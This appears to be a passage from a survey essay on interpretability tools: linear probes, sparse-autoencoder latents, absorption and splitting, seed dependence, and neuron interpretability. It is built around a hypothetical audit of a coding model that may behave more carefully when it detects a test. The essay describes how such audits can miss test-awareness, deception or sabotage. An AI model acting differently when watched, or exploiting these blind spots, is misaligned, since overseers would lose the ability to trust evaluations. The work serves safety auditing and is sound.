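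An audit that relies on linear probes can miss a feature even if the feature is a direction, as the strong form says, because other features may crowd it too much for a probe to read it. This may be rare among features that matter, because a neuron in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum of the activation and would face the same limit.

A second result is that the direction a feature adds to the activation can differ from the direction used to read it. Take a layer with two neurons in which "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, since it gives 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). The probe (0, 1) reads "happy" equally well. If an auditor steers with the "cat" probe by adding (1, −1) to the activation, the reading for "cat" rises by 2 and the reading for "happy" falls by 1. If the model's output then becomes gloomier,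 the auditor may infer that the model connects cats with sadness, when in fact the added vector lowered "happy" directly. Adding (1, 0) would have changed "cat" alone. Garg and colleagues show that the two directions for a feature can be almost at right angles, although they must nearly coincide if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

### Rare facts

The formats described so far depend on what the feature is and how much space the network has, but training data also matter. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. They call a relation linear if one formula, *W h* + *b*, turns the model's activation for the subject into its activation for the object. How well the formula worked correlated strongly, at every stage of training, with how often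 the subject and object appeared together in the training text. Lee and colleagues report that the formula worked for countries and capitals but failed for companies and their chief executives, although earlier researchers had found that models know that relation well.

This finding is a problem for auditors, who look for things that should be rare in the training data, such as plans to deceive a safety tester. But it is a correlation, and it concerns maps between facts. Such maps also use a broader definition of linearity than steering vectors do, one that would count the weekday rotation as linear. The finding gives auditors reason to distrust a failed search for something rare, but it doesn't show that models generally represent rare concepts non-linearly.

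### An assumption of method

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They sorted a selection of these papers by how each used the hypothesis. Eleven offer supporting examples, six offer counterexamples, and one, by Merullo and colleagues, investigates when the hypothesis holds. Thirty-eight use it as a methodological assumption, to justify linear probes, steering vectors or the linear parts of sparse autoencoders. Two of the 38 also appear among the supporting examples, but most use the hypothesis to justify their choice of tool without examining it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and steer models through their activations, explicitly describes the whole approach as built on the hypothesis.

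The individual results of such papers still hold if the hypothesis fails somewhere. A steering vector that made a model more polite, for example, did have that effect. But the failure weakens the claim that linear tools were the right ones to use, especially if nobody tried an alternative. White and colleagues tried one in 2021, replacing a linear probe for the grammatical structure of sentences with a non-linear version that recovered the structure more accurately in several languages.

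Lee and colleagues add that papers often justify a method with evidence about another layer or another feature. Auditors can easily do the same. For example, an auditor might probe a middle layer for sabotage and cite the theory of Park and colleagues in support, although their result is about the last layer and pairs of words.

### Whether the weak form can fail, and whether it is enough

The survey's sharpest criticism is that the weak form, "some features are directions", cannot be refuted. If somebody finds a feature that is not a direction, a defender can always reply that the claim did not cover that feature. The criticism is logically correct, because a single feature that is a direction proves the claim, however many others are not.

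But the charge does less harm than it seems to, because researchers have found linear features. OthelloGPT's "mine" and "yours" are directions that can be read almost perfectly and that change the model's moves when researchers alter them. Lee and colleagues correctly object that each new language model is a new case, but a researcher can look for a linear feature in each one and will probably find one quickly. The weak form is therefore better described as an established fact than as an untestable hypothesis. Its real defect is that it gives no information about features nobody has examined. Smith's "many" would be more informative if it were replaced with a claim about what share of a certain kind of feature is linear in a certain model, which researchers could test on a sample and possibly refute.

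How much of the hypothesis an audit needs depends on what it reports. An auditor who finds a direction for "this is a test" in the coding model, and confirms it with an intervention, needs the hypothesis to hold only for that model, layer, feature and set of prompts.

An auditor who finds nothing has no direction to test, and the weak form doesn't help, since "this is a test" may not be among the features it covers. This auditor needs the conditional claim that if this model represented tests in any form that affected its behaviour, the probes would have detected it. This claim resembles the linear subspace hypothesis, restricted to one concept in one model. It is much narrower than the strong form, which covers every feature of every network. But it also requires that a linear probe can read the feature at a place where the auditor looked, which the strong form doesn't guarantee, because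 a feature can be a direction without being readable.

Evidence from other models gives this conditional claim some support. Lee and colleagues list linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, political outlook, refusal and geographical location in several families of language models. The known exceptions are mostly numbers, positions in a sequence, uncommon facts and quantities that repeat in cycles. "This is a test" looks more like the first group, so a careful search that finds nothing should make an auditor somewhat more confident that the model doesn't represent tests. It is hard to say how much more, because researchers chose which concepts to study rather than sampling at random from everything a model represents.

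No theorem yet justifies applying a result about an older model to a new one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a proof that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Successive releases of a commercial model have different output probabilities, so the proof does not cover them.

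Even if the conditional claim is true, the audit can still go wrong. Smith borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea of *tacit* representation, in which a system behaves as if it followed a rule that isn't stored anywhere in it. A chess program can move its knights correctly without any internal state that represents the rule for knights, if many smaller processes together produce the right moves. Similarly, the coding model might work more carefully on test prompts because it responds separately to many details that tests tend to share, without ever forming a representation of "this is a test". The auditor would then be right that no such representation exists, but the company would be wrong to conclude that the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

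## Whether sparse-autoencoder latents belong to the model

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts to look for, so it appeals to auditors who don't know in advance what might be wrong with a model. But they then have to decide whether the latents are parts of the model or just a convenient way of dividing up the model's activations.

The best-known demonstration came from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, to security flaws in code and to deception. Changing the strength of some of these latents changed the model's output in the way their labels suggested. They called the latents features, but wrote that they had no rigorous way to evaluate whether the latents captured what the model computes.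 Later researchers have tested this link between latents and the model's computation in several ways, and many of their results are evidence against simply equating latents with features.

### What the loss rewards

The encoder half of an autoencoder computes how strongly each latent is active on an activation *h*:

*aᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ*·*h* + *cᵢ*)

The decoder half adds up the latents' directions, weighted by these strengths, to produce a reconstruction:

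*ĥ* = *c* + Σ *aᵢdᵢ*

The loss has the same two terms as before, reconstruction error and sparsity, but the penalty now multiplies each strength by the length of the latent's direction, ‖*dᵢ*‖:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *aᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖

The extra factor stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction, which would leave the reconstruction the same.

The method builds in the assumptions that features are additive, through the decoder's sum, and that few are active at once, through the penalty. The auditor must also choose the size of the dictionary, and with it how finely to divide the model's activity. Templeton and colleagues tried about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

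The penalty also affects what an auditor can see. Suppose the activation contains a single feature of strength *s*, and the dictionary has a unit-length direction that matches it exactly. If the latent's strength is *a*, the loss is (*s* − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is smallest at *a* = *s* − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore understates the feature's strength by λ/2, or misses the feature if its strength is below λ/2. TopK autoencoders avoid this understatement by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest latents on each input, but they still discard the rest.

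The loss has no term for the model's output, for how well people can understand the latents, or for whether the latents match the model's own units. Two networks with identical activations at this layer would therefore get the same dictionary, even if their later layers used those activations differently. Researchers expect readable latents on the theory that the model's features are sparse and additive, so that expectation is only as well supported as the theory.

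### A latent for L that misses "lion"

Even when a model's features are sparse and additive, the loss can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a model represents "this word starts with L" by a direction *u* and "this word is 'lion'" by a direction *v*, where both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The activation for "lamp" is *u*, and the activation for "lion" is *u* + *v*. An autoencoder with two latents could use the model's own directions, or it could replace *v* with a direction halfway between the two:

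| Dictionary | Penalty on "lamp" | Penalty on "lion" |
|---|---|---|
| *u* and *v* | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| *u* and (*u* + *v*)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. An encoder can easily compute that dictionary's two latents. One is (*u* − *v*)·*h*, which is 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion", and the other is √2 *v*·*h*, which is 0 for "lamp" and √2 for "lion". The auditor would see a latent that is active on "lamp", "ladder" and "lemon" and label it "starts with L", although it is inactive on "lion".

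Researchers call this *absorption*, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a path from the correct dictionary to the absorbed one. If the second direction is *v* + δ*u*, the penalty on "lion" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Training can therefore reach the absorbed dictionary by small steps. The calculation compares only dictionaries along this path, so it doesn't prove that the best dictionary always has absorption.

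Chanin and colleagues found a real case of absorption in Google's Gemma-2-2B, which Shi and colleagues recount. One latent was active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short", which had its own latent. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6 points. Removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, so the model had been using the information that the general latent failed to show. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35 per cent and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. All these tests concerned first letters, and the rates depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

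In the invented audit, latent 4,112 carried the label "text that looks like a test". Suppose a more specific latent for hacking exercises has absorbed it on those prompts, so that latent 4,112 is already at zero there. When the auditor sets it to zero on a hacking exercise, nothing changes, and the model still behaves carefully. The auditor would count this as evidence that the model's careful behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests, even though the intervention didn't alter the model's representation of tests.

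*Splitting* is a related effect, in which a general latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several specific ones in a larger dictionary. A latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, may become separate latents for its digits and its letters. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that this does not show that the model lacks a general concept of base64. Dorrell proves that at an optimum of the loss, no latent is active only while another one is. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "starts with L" latent and a "lion" latent that is active only alongside it, even if the model has that hierarchy. Dorrell also shows that as a dictionary gets very large, the loss favours ever finer categories. Shi and colleagues report an extreme case in which the data had only two clusters, yet a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss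 than the best dictionary of two.

These results describe the dictionaries with the lowest loss, but training may produce different ones. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial activations made from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, many of them in pairs where one feature never occurred without the other. Theory suggested that the autoencoders would merge such pairs. None did, and none recovered all 256 features. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, yet the latent closest to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The autoencoders were also 10 to 28 times less sparse than the true features. Plascencia used the plainest design, without the refinements that many researchers now add, so other autoencoders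 may do better. But an auditor can't take good reconstruction as evidence that the latents match the true features.

### How many latents should be active

Auditors usually treat the average number of active latents as a matter of convenience. Using more active latents makes the description more accurate but longer. The standard way to compare designs is to plot reconstruction accuracy against sparsity and prefer the design that reconstructs best at each level of sparsity.

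Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in experiments for *Sparse but Wrong* that this comparison can select the wrong dictionary. They made artificial activations from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with 11 active latents learned all 50 features. With only 5 active latents, the autoencoder mixed features that tended to occur together, and its average squared error was 2.73. When they limited the correct dictionary to 5 active latents as well, its error was 4.88, so the usual comparison would have favoured the incorrect dictionary. They also prove that with fewer active latents than active features, gradient-based training tends to move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

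Such mixing includes features that tend not to occur together. In their example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", since texts about one are rarely about the other. Every latent was partly wrong when they allowed too few active latents, but many were still correct when they allowed too many. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active latents.

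Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check in which an auditor trains autoencoders on the model at several sparsity levels and chooses the level where the latents' directions are closest to right angles with each other. In their artificial data, this method picked the true number of active features. In Gemma-2-2B, it picked the level where latents worked best for classifying text. The check is useful, but it also relies on the theoretical assumptions that there is a correct number of active features to find and that the features' directions are nearly at right angles. In the main artificial data, the researchers had made all the features' directions exactly perpendicular.

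### The geometry each design looks for

The design of the encoder also affects which concepts a latent can match. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that a latent can correspond to one concept only if the region of activation space where it is active matches the way the model arranges that concept. With the encoder above, a latent is active wherever *wᵢ*·*h* + *cᵢ* is greater than zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK autoencoder, whether a latent is active also depends on how its value compares with those of the other latents. An auditor who switches from one design to the other may therefore get different latents even though the model is the same. An auditor who knew how the model arranged its concepts could choose a design to suit that arrangement, but the arrangement is part of what the auditor was using the autoencoder to find out.

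The circle of weekdays is a difficult case for any of these designs. Two directions are enough to span the plane of a circle, but an autoencoder can also cover the circle with many latents, each active on a short stretch. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) traces the difficulty to the assumption that concepts are directions. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of its experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, five designs mostly spread curved representations over many more latents than the space required. When the concept was calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits. An auditor could label a "1980s" latent correctly and still not notice that the model arranges all years along one curve.

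Researchers have also designed autoencoders to prevent absorption. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation several times, first from a small group of latents and then from larger groups that contain it. If "starts with L" is in the smallest group and "lion" is not, the "starts with L" latent has to activate on "lion", because otherwise the smallest group would reconstruct the activation for that word badly. Shi and colleagues discuss a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries in which enlarging the dictionary made absorption worse for every design except this one. But they point out that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the latents doesn't show that the model uses it.

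An experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which Shi and colleagues also report, shows how much the choice of design can matter. The data came from 3,200 random directions, all equally likely to be active, and each dictionary had 3,200 latents. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions and Matryoshka 0.03 per cent. BatchTopK, which picks the strongest latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input separately, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions while explaining about two-thirds of the variance. Real models don't have features scattered at random like this, so the ranking may not carry over to them. But researchers could detect these failures only because they knew the correct directions, which an auditor does not know.

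### Dictionaries from different seeds

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If the autoencoder finds the units that the model really has, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the same activations in the same order. An algorithm then matched each latent with a counterpart in the other autoencoder, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. The researchers counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

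The two dictionaries shared only 30 per cent of their 131,072 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent of 32,768 on Pythia 160M, a small research model. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good labels. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted the latent's activity.

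Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less between runs than smaller ones do. This is evidence against one possible explanation of the unshared latents, that the model has far more features than a dictionary can hold and each run finds a different selection. If that were so, the unshared latents could all be real, but larger dictionaries should overlap more, since each would contain a larger part of the same list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

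How much the latents differ between runs depends on the method. Older designs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK, and earlier researchers had found over 90 per cent agreement with smaller dictionaries on GPT-2. Longer training also improved consistency. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually, but together they occupied a similar subspace in each run. Only their directions within that subspace seemed to vary.

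An auditor can train several autoencoders and trust a latent more if it appears in all of them. Agreement doesn't prove that the latent belongs to the model, because every run uses the same loss, and a loss that favours absorption will favour it in every run. Disagreement between runs is a bigger problem for an auditor who reports that no latent represents deception, since another seed might have produced one.

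### How a latent gets its label

After a language model has described a latent from the passages that activate it most, researchers usually score the description by whether it predicts the latent's behaviour. In *detection* scoring, a model reads the description and picks out the passages on which the latent should be active. In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether the latent was active on those words. Paulo and Belrose used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each latent, and the average detection score in their Pythia dictionaries was 0.72.

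A high score shows that the description predicts when the latent is active, at least on passages like those in the test. The "starts with L" latent could easily score high. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well a latent's description fitted the text on which it was active. A latent that is active only on words beginning with L gets a 3 on this scale, however many such words it misses. Detection scoring does include inactive passages, but a random sample of a hundred would probably not include "lion", a word the latent misses.

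A high score for a latent's description doesn't show that the model uses the latent, just as a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. In the extreme case, there may be nothing to describe. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people the sentences with the highest values along single coordinates of BERT, an early language model. People found a pattern in 80 per cent of these sets, in 82 per cent of sets chosen with random directions, and in 14 per cent of sets of random sentences. They confidently gave one coordinate three incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text. Testing a label on a new kind of text is therefore a useful precaution that takes an auditor little effort, though it won't show whether the model uses what the label describes.

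### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

If a label score measures what a model has learned, it should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised their weights. They trained autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models, had a language model label 100 latents from each, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

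In the larger models, trained and random networks scored about the same. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored better than the random ones.

A random network can produce readable latents because its input is text. Most words are rare, and as long as a word has a fixed code, even random layers will tend to give it a recognisable activation. The latents in the randomised models mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained models, the latents became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect if the model were forming more abstract features. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find something extra in trained models, and that their result shows only that the usual scores fail to reveal it. An auditor could run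 the same comparison, but would have to train another autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model.

A chess-playing model makes a better test because researchers know what the board looks like. Shi and colleagues report that latents from a trained chess model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, against 0.01 for latents from a random network. The autoencoder had found something the model had learned, although linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98.

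*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the autoencoder and leaves the model unchanged. Shi and colleagues report that its researchers froze the latents' encoder or decoder directions at random starting values, or barely let the decoder directions move, and trained everything else as usual. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of editing what the model recalls about a subject, they scored 0.73 against 0.72, although neither kind did well at the other layers tested. On a harder task, where researchers had to control a known behaviour of GPT-2 by changing only a few latents, random directions did much worse than learned ones. Learned directions therefore matter for some purposes, but an auditor who reports only a label score gives no evidence that they do.

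### When there is only one possible dictionary

The disagreement between seeds would matter less if the activations were guaranteed to have only one correct decomposition, but without further assumptions they are not. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) illustrate this in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* with a network that has two possible activations, each occurring half the time. In one theory, there are two concepts, and each always produces its own activation. In another, concept A occurs three-quarters of the time and produces the first activation in two cases out of three, while concept B always produces the second. The first activation then occurs with probability ¾ × ⅔ = ½, so both theories predict the same data. But the second activation always indicates the same concept under the first theory, while under the second it is equally likely to have come from A or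 B. Squires and Ravikumar show how restricting the permitted theories can remove such ambiguities. The restrictions are themselves assumptions about the model, and more activations of the same kind would not test them.

The most ambitious attempt to supply and test such assumptions is Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list of *M*, whose directions are different enough to identify which features are present. They then prove that if every set of *K* features occurs together, at sufficiently varied strengths, the correct dictionary is the only one of its size and sparsity that describes the activations exactly. Under the same condition, no dictionary can do so with fewer than *K* latents active at a time, and a smaller dictionary would need at least 2*K* on some inputs.

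The theorem doesn't establish that models have such features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take its strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, given how much dictionaries vary in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover "lion", which never occurs without "starts with L". For hierarchies they prove a weaker result, about when latents are active instead of their exact directions. It requires that a specific feature can be stronger than the general one. For example, the activation ½*u* + *v* would rule out the absorbed dictionary, because rebuilding that activation from *u* and (*u* + *v*)/√2 takes a strength of −½ for *u*, and strengths can't be negative. In the earlier example, both features always had strength 1, so nothing prevented absorption. The theorem doesn't establish which of the two situations is closer to a real model.

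The theory predicts that a small dictionary will recover the most common features and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had close counterparts in every one of five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components, an older method for finding the main directions in data. A latent for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered in the largest ones, as the theory predicted for splitting. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about sparsity.

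These results are the best evidence so far that some latents reflect stable units rather than accidents of training. They are consistent with Paulo and Belrose's observation that the most frequently active latents were those all their runs shared. But the theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't predict a specific percentage, and a lower figure would not have refuted it. The researchers have not yet tested the predictions on the internal activations of a model that generates text, which are what auditors study.

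Even if the theory is right, it guarantees recovery only for features that are common compared with everything the dictionary leaves out, so it gives auditors little assurance about rare ones. A representation of "this is a safety test" might rarely be active in ordinary text, so a dictionary trained on such text could easily lack it. Auditors can train on text that contains many more tests, but they would have to suspect in advance that tests matter.

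### What latents are good for

A latent may be useful whether or not it matches a feature. By 2025, researchers were comparing latents with simpler tools on practical tasks, and Shi and colleagues review the results. Kantamneni and colleagues built classifiers from latents and compared them with ordinary probes when training data were scarce, unbalanced, badly labelled or different from the test data. The probes did better on average in all four conditions, although the latents did better on some datasets. Wu and colleagues compared autoencoders with prompting, further training, probes and simple steering vectors, and found the autoencoders uncompetitive at detecting concepts and at steering. Other researchers have since reported autoencoders that beat simple baselines at steering.

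These comparisons suggest that latents are a poor choice for an auditor who wants to detect a known concept, but they don't settle whether latents belong to the model. A probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept, so it could outperform a latent that matched the model's feature exactly. Successful steering doesn't settle this question either. Templeton and colleagues used latents to change Claude's behaviour, which shows that those directions affect the output. But the researchers chose their examples and adjusted the steering strengths by hand, and a latent that mixed French poetry with several other things could still make a model write French poetry.

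The strongest practical case for latents is that they can suggest concepts nobody had thought of. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that people should use autoencoders for this and not for acting on concepts they already know, and Shi and colleagues draw a similar distinction. This use requires very little theory. The auditor treats a latent as a lead, collects new examples of whatever it seems to respond to, and tests the model on them with probes, interventions or ordinary prompts. If the latent turns out to be an artefact, the auditor has lost some time. In contests to find a fault planted in a model, latents have sometimes led teams to it.

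Suppose the auditor of the coding model browses the 100,000 latents and finds one labelled "code that nobody will review". The auditor can then write tasks with and without a reviewer and compare the quality of the code, and the result will stand even if the latent doesn't closely match anything in the model. The auditor could conclude much less from not finding such a latent, because the model's representation of unreviewed code could be too weak or too rare for the autoencoder to pick up, or more specific latents could have absorbed it.

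## Whether networks need to be untangled before they can be read

Researchers train sparse autoencoders because they doubt that a network's own neurons can be interpreted. If they are wrong, an auditor could study the neurons directly, without a dictionary that depends on an arbitrary size and a random seed and contains absorbed latents. For several years much of the field thought this hopeless, because superposition seemed to explain why neurons were so hard to interpret. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that most neurons can be interpreted.

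The neurons in dispute sit in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each transformer layer that works on one token at a time. The MLP reads the residual stream, computes a number *aᵢ* for each neuron, and adds to the stream

*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …

where *wᵢ* is a fixed output vector belonging to neuron *i*. An autoencoder's reconstruction has the same form, but the model really computes this sum, while the autoencoder's sum only approximates an activation that the model arrived at in some other way.

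### A car among the dogs

The idea that networks are tangled began with InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that in 2019 he and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it, and published the circuit in 2020 as an example of superposition.

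*Toy Models of Superposition* showed in 2022 how a network could store more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest case, a network has one number in which to store two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of them zero or positive. It stores *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and reads the features back as max(0, *h*) and max(0, −*h*). Both readings are right whenever at least one feature is zero. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, this scheme fails on one input in 10,000, whereas storing only *x*₁ would lose *x*₂ on one input in 100. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features and found that the networks learned such arrangements when the features were rare enough. These experiments showed that networks can learn superposition, but did not establish that language models do.

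Ratings of real neurons seemed to fill the gap. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project started by Cammarata found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition explained these results and implied a remedy, which was to train sparse autoencoders.

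However, the ratings showed polysemanticity, which can have other causes. A comment on the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a neuron that tracks entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. An observer without that concept would see the neuron respond when two gases mix and in other situations that seem unrelated to gases. They would call the neuron polysemantic because they lacked the concept that connects these situations.

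### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks he and Olah misread their circuit. If the network had stored its car feature in dog-detecting neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination back out, and none does. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

The essay instead attributes the messy late layers of InceptionV1 to faults in the architecture that made them overflow, and to weak tools that made them look worse than they were. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Under the superposition hypothesis, a smaller network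 should pack more unrelated things into each neuron, but the smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car.

That comparison is the best evidence in the essay, because only the architecture changed. But it concerns image models, and for language models the evidence is an estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. About 90 per cent of what Cammarata calls neuron *poles* had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

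A pole is one sign of a neuron's value. In most current models a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream *h*:

*a* = SiLU(*g*·*h*) × (*u*·*h*)

Here *g* and *u* are lists of weights, and SiLU is a function whose output is close to its input when the input is large and positive, and close to zero when the input is large and negative. The first factor therefore acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of *a* depends on the second factor, so the same neuron adds a positive multiple of *w* to the stream in some contexts and a negative multiple in others. Cammarata counts these two cases separately.

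This is a reasonable way to count, because later layers can tell *w* from −*w*. But each pole of *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ represents one feature, so the simplest known case of superposition would get a perfect score. A high count of clean poles is therefore compatible with some superposition, and such counts can't be compared directly with the 2023 ratings.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining untidiness comes from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata followed neurons through training and saw how each part developed from an earlier one, so the claim is more than a generous interpretation. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its parts an arbitrary mixture.

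### How weak an activation has to be before it can be ignored

As Cammarata says in a note, the 90 per cent depends on what an auditor counts as a single job and which activations the auditor dismisses as too weak to count. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people around him, and one for the *Titanic* activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Looking only at strong activations in small samples, Cammarata finds that about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. The tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One tool attributed unrelated jobs to the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at preceding text and missed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

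Ignoring weak activations is safe only if the model does little with them, which an earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt. *Anthropic's SoLU*, a set of notes on that experiment, describes a change to the MLP that made more neurons interpretable but hurt performance. An extra normalisation step restored performance, but the researchers came to suspect that it did so partly by letting superposition back in through the smaller activations.

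*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests how much the weak activations matter. The model tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a *mixture of experts*, in which each MLP consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each run raised the model's average prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9 per cent.

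But an auditor who looks only at the average can miss a lot. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from the kind of situation being audited, and the deletion makes the loss on those tokens ten times as large while leaving the others unchanged. The average loss then rises by 0.9 per cent, well within the 2.9 per cent.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits they took part in. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One "Colorado" neuron had a rare second use for "tornado", and the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model given a description could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, since the description "Colorado" would pass even though it leaves out the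 neuron's second use. In a harder test, the agents used the descriptions to write new passages, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be unlikely if the descriptions were wrong about what drives the neurons.

The sparsity figure came from one model. On the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep. In every family of ordinary, or dense, models, the share fell as the models grew, for example from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed for each token went up:

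| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The title overstates the result, because neurons can be numerous and still each have a single function. But the result does affect how an audit could use them. An auditor with a perfect label for every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would still have 286,000 labels to consider for a single token, and would need another method to find the few that matter to the question.

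The 92.2 per cent figure also leaves out one expert that is always on. With that expert included, inneratom-ai found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together needs only 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts tokens before they reach the expert neurons. The inneratom-ai team has not yet checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model.

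### The text on which a neuron is judged

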